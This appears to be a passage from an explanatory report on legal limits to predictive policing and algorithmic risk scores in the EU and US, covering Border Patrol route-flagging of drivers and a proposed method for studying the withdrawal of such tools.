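Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of police using AI to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

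The ban has large exceptions and is far narrower than the one Amnesty proposed. It does not cover software that helps an official assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts". It also generally does not cover forecasts about places, so most uses of a product like PredPol would remain legal. A tool that estimates reoffending partly from a person's criminal record would probably count as high-risk, which means it would be subject to legal duties but not banned. The word "solely" again creates a loophole. A vendor can't avoid this ban by having a human approve each result, but might avoid it by adding facts about a past offence to the profile.

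A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities, including the police. Fines became possible in August 2025, when several governments had not yet named the regulators who would impose them. No published decision seems to have tested the ban on crime prediction.

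In the United States, the clearest bans are local. Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020. Oakland and voters in Bellingham, Washington, did the same in 2021, and these bans appear to remain in force. Santa Cruz's city council can still approve a product if it finds that the product is supported by peer-reviewed research and will not perpetuate bias.

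Such bans depend on how a city defines prediction. PredPol's chief executive told KQED that "the 'predictive' aspect is only a small part of what we do". A police force may be able to keep its forecasting tool by calling it a crime map. Councils can also loosen bans after passing them. In 2022, New Orleans relaxed its ban on face recognition, which it had passed together with a ban on predictive policing less than two years earlier.

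State laws tend not to restrict ordinary risk scores. Since January 2026, Texas has barred government bodies from giving people a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of their lives. This law would probably not apply to a pretrial score, because courts use it to make the decision it was built for.

### Flagging drivers by their routes

While cities were restricting crime forecasts, the US Border Patrol was expanding its monitoring of drivers. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency used a nationwide network of plate readers, some hidden in roadside equipment, and an algorithm that flagged cars for suspicious routes. Agents could then ask local police to stop a flagged car. The officers might give an ordinary reason for the stop, such as speeding, before questioning the driver and searching the car. The Border Patrol's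 parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, said it used plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies governed their use.

Residents of Southern California noticed new plate readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol, and some residents had confusing encounters with agents, according to The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026). In September 2026, 404 Media reported that Border Patrol teams had also analysed Americans' financial activity to pick out drivers. Davis (2026), summarising that report, describes a Montana case in which police stopped a driver after an analyst flagged patterns allegedly associated with drug trafficking. The agency declined to say which financial data it used or whether it obtained warrants.

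Local police can buy similar software. An October report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a traffic stop of a driver on a road trip from Louisiana towards Florida. The officer first complained that the driver had stayed too long in the left lane, then mentioned "suspicious travel patterns" and brought up a map of places where cameras had recorded the car. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, notes that plate readers also have accepted uses, such as finding stolen cars. The ACLU objects to software that searches everyone's movements for possible suspects.

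As with alerts for a rare illness, even a very good algorithm would flag mostly innocent drivers if few drivers are smugglers. The Border Patrol does not appear to have published how often its flags are correct.

These drivers have little chance of starting a campaign like the ones Johnson and colleagues studied. A driver stopped for speeding has no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved, and if the search finds nothing, there may be no court case in which a lawyer could ask. A city's ban on predictive policing also doesn't bind a federal agency, though the city could order its own officers not to make stops at the agency's request.

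### Studying a withdrawal

An agency that has decided to drop a tool could withdraw it from some offices before others, in random order. Researchers would then subtract the change in offices that still have the tool from the change in offices that have lost it:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A stands for the offices that drop the tool, B for those that keep it, 1 for before, and 2 for after. The figures in this example are invented.

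| Per 1,000 children | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations, score dropped | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Investigations, score kept | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Hospital visits for injuries, score dropped | 12.0 | 11.8 | −0.2 |
| Hospital visits for injuries, score kept | 12.2 | 11.4 | −0.8 |

Per 1,000 children, dropping the score would have prevented four investigations but led to 0.6 more hospital visits for injuries than keeping it. Anyone who looked only at the offices without the score would have thought that both figures had improved. People who knew both effects might still disagree about whether the trade was worthwhile.

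The offices that lose the score should also try more than one replacement. With only one, a bad result might be due to a poor replacement instead of the loss of the score. Oregon takes reports through a single statewide hotline, so it would have had to assign households, as the Colorado trial did, instead of offices.

Researchers should also record any new software the offices later buy, because in Los Angeles and Arkansas another system soon replaced the old one. For police tools, they would also need a record of every stop, including those in which officers found nothing.

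Few agencies can retrain all their staff at once, so some offices will usually keep the old tool longer than others. An agency could draw lots to decide which, and this would give researchers a comparison group. Schwerzmann would presumably object to sentencing anyone by score for longer for the sake of research, but the delay would usually happen anyway.
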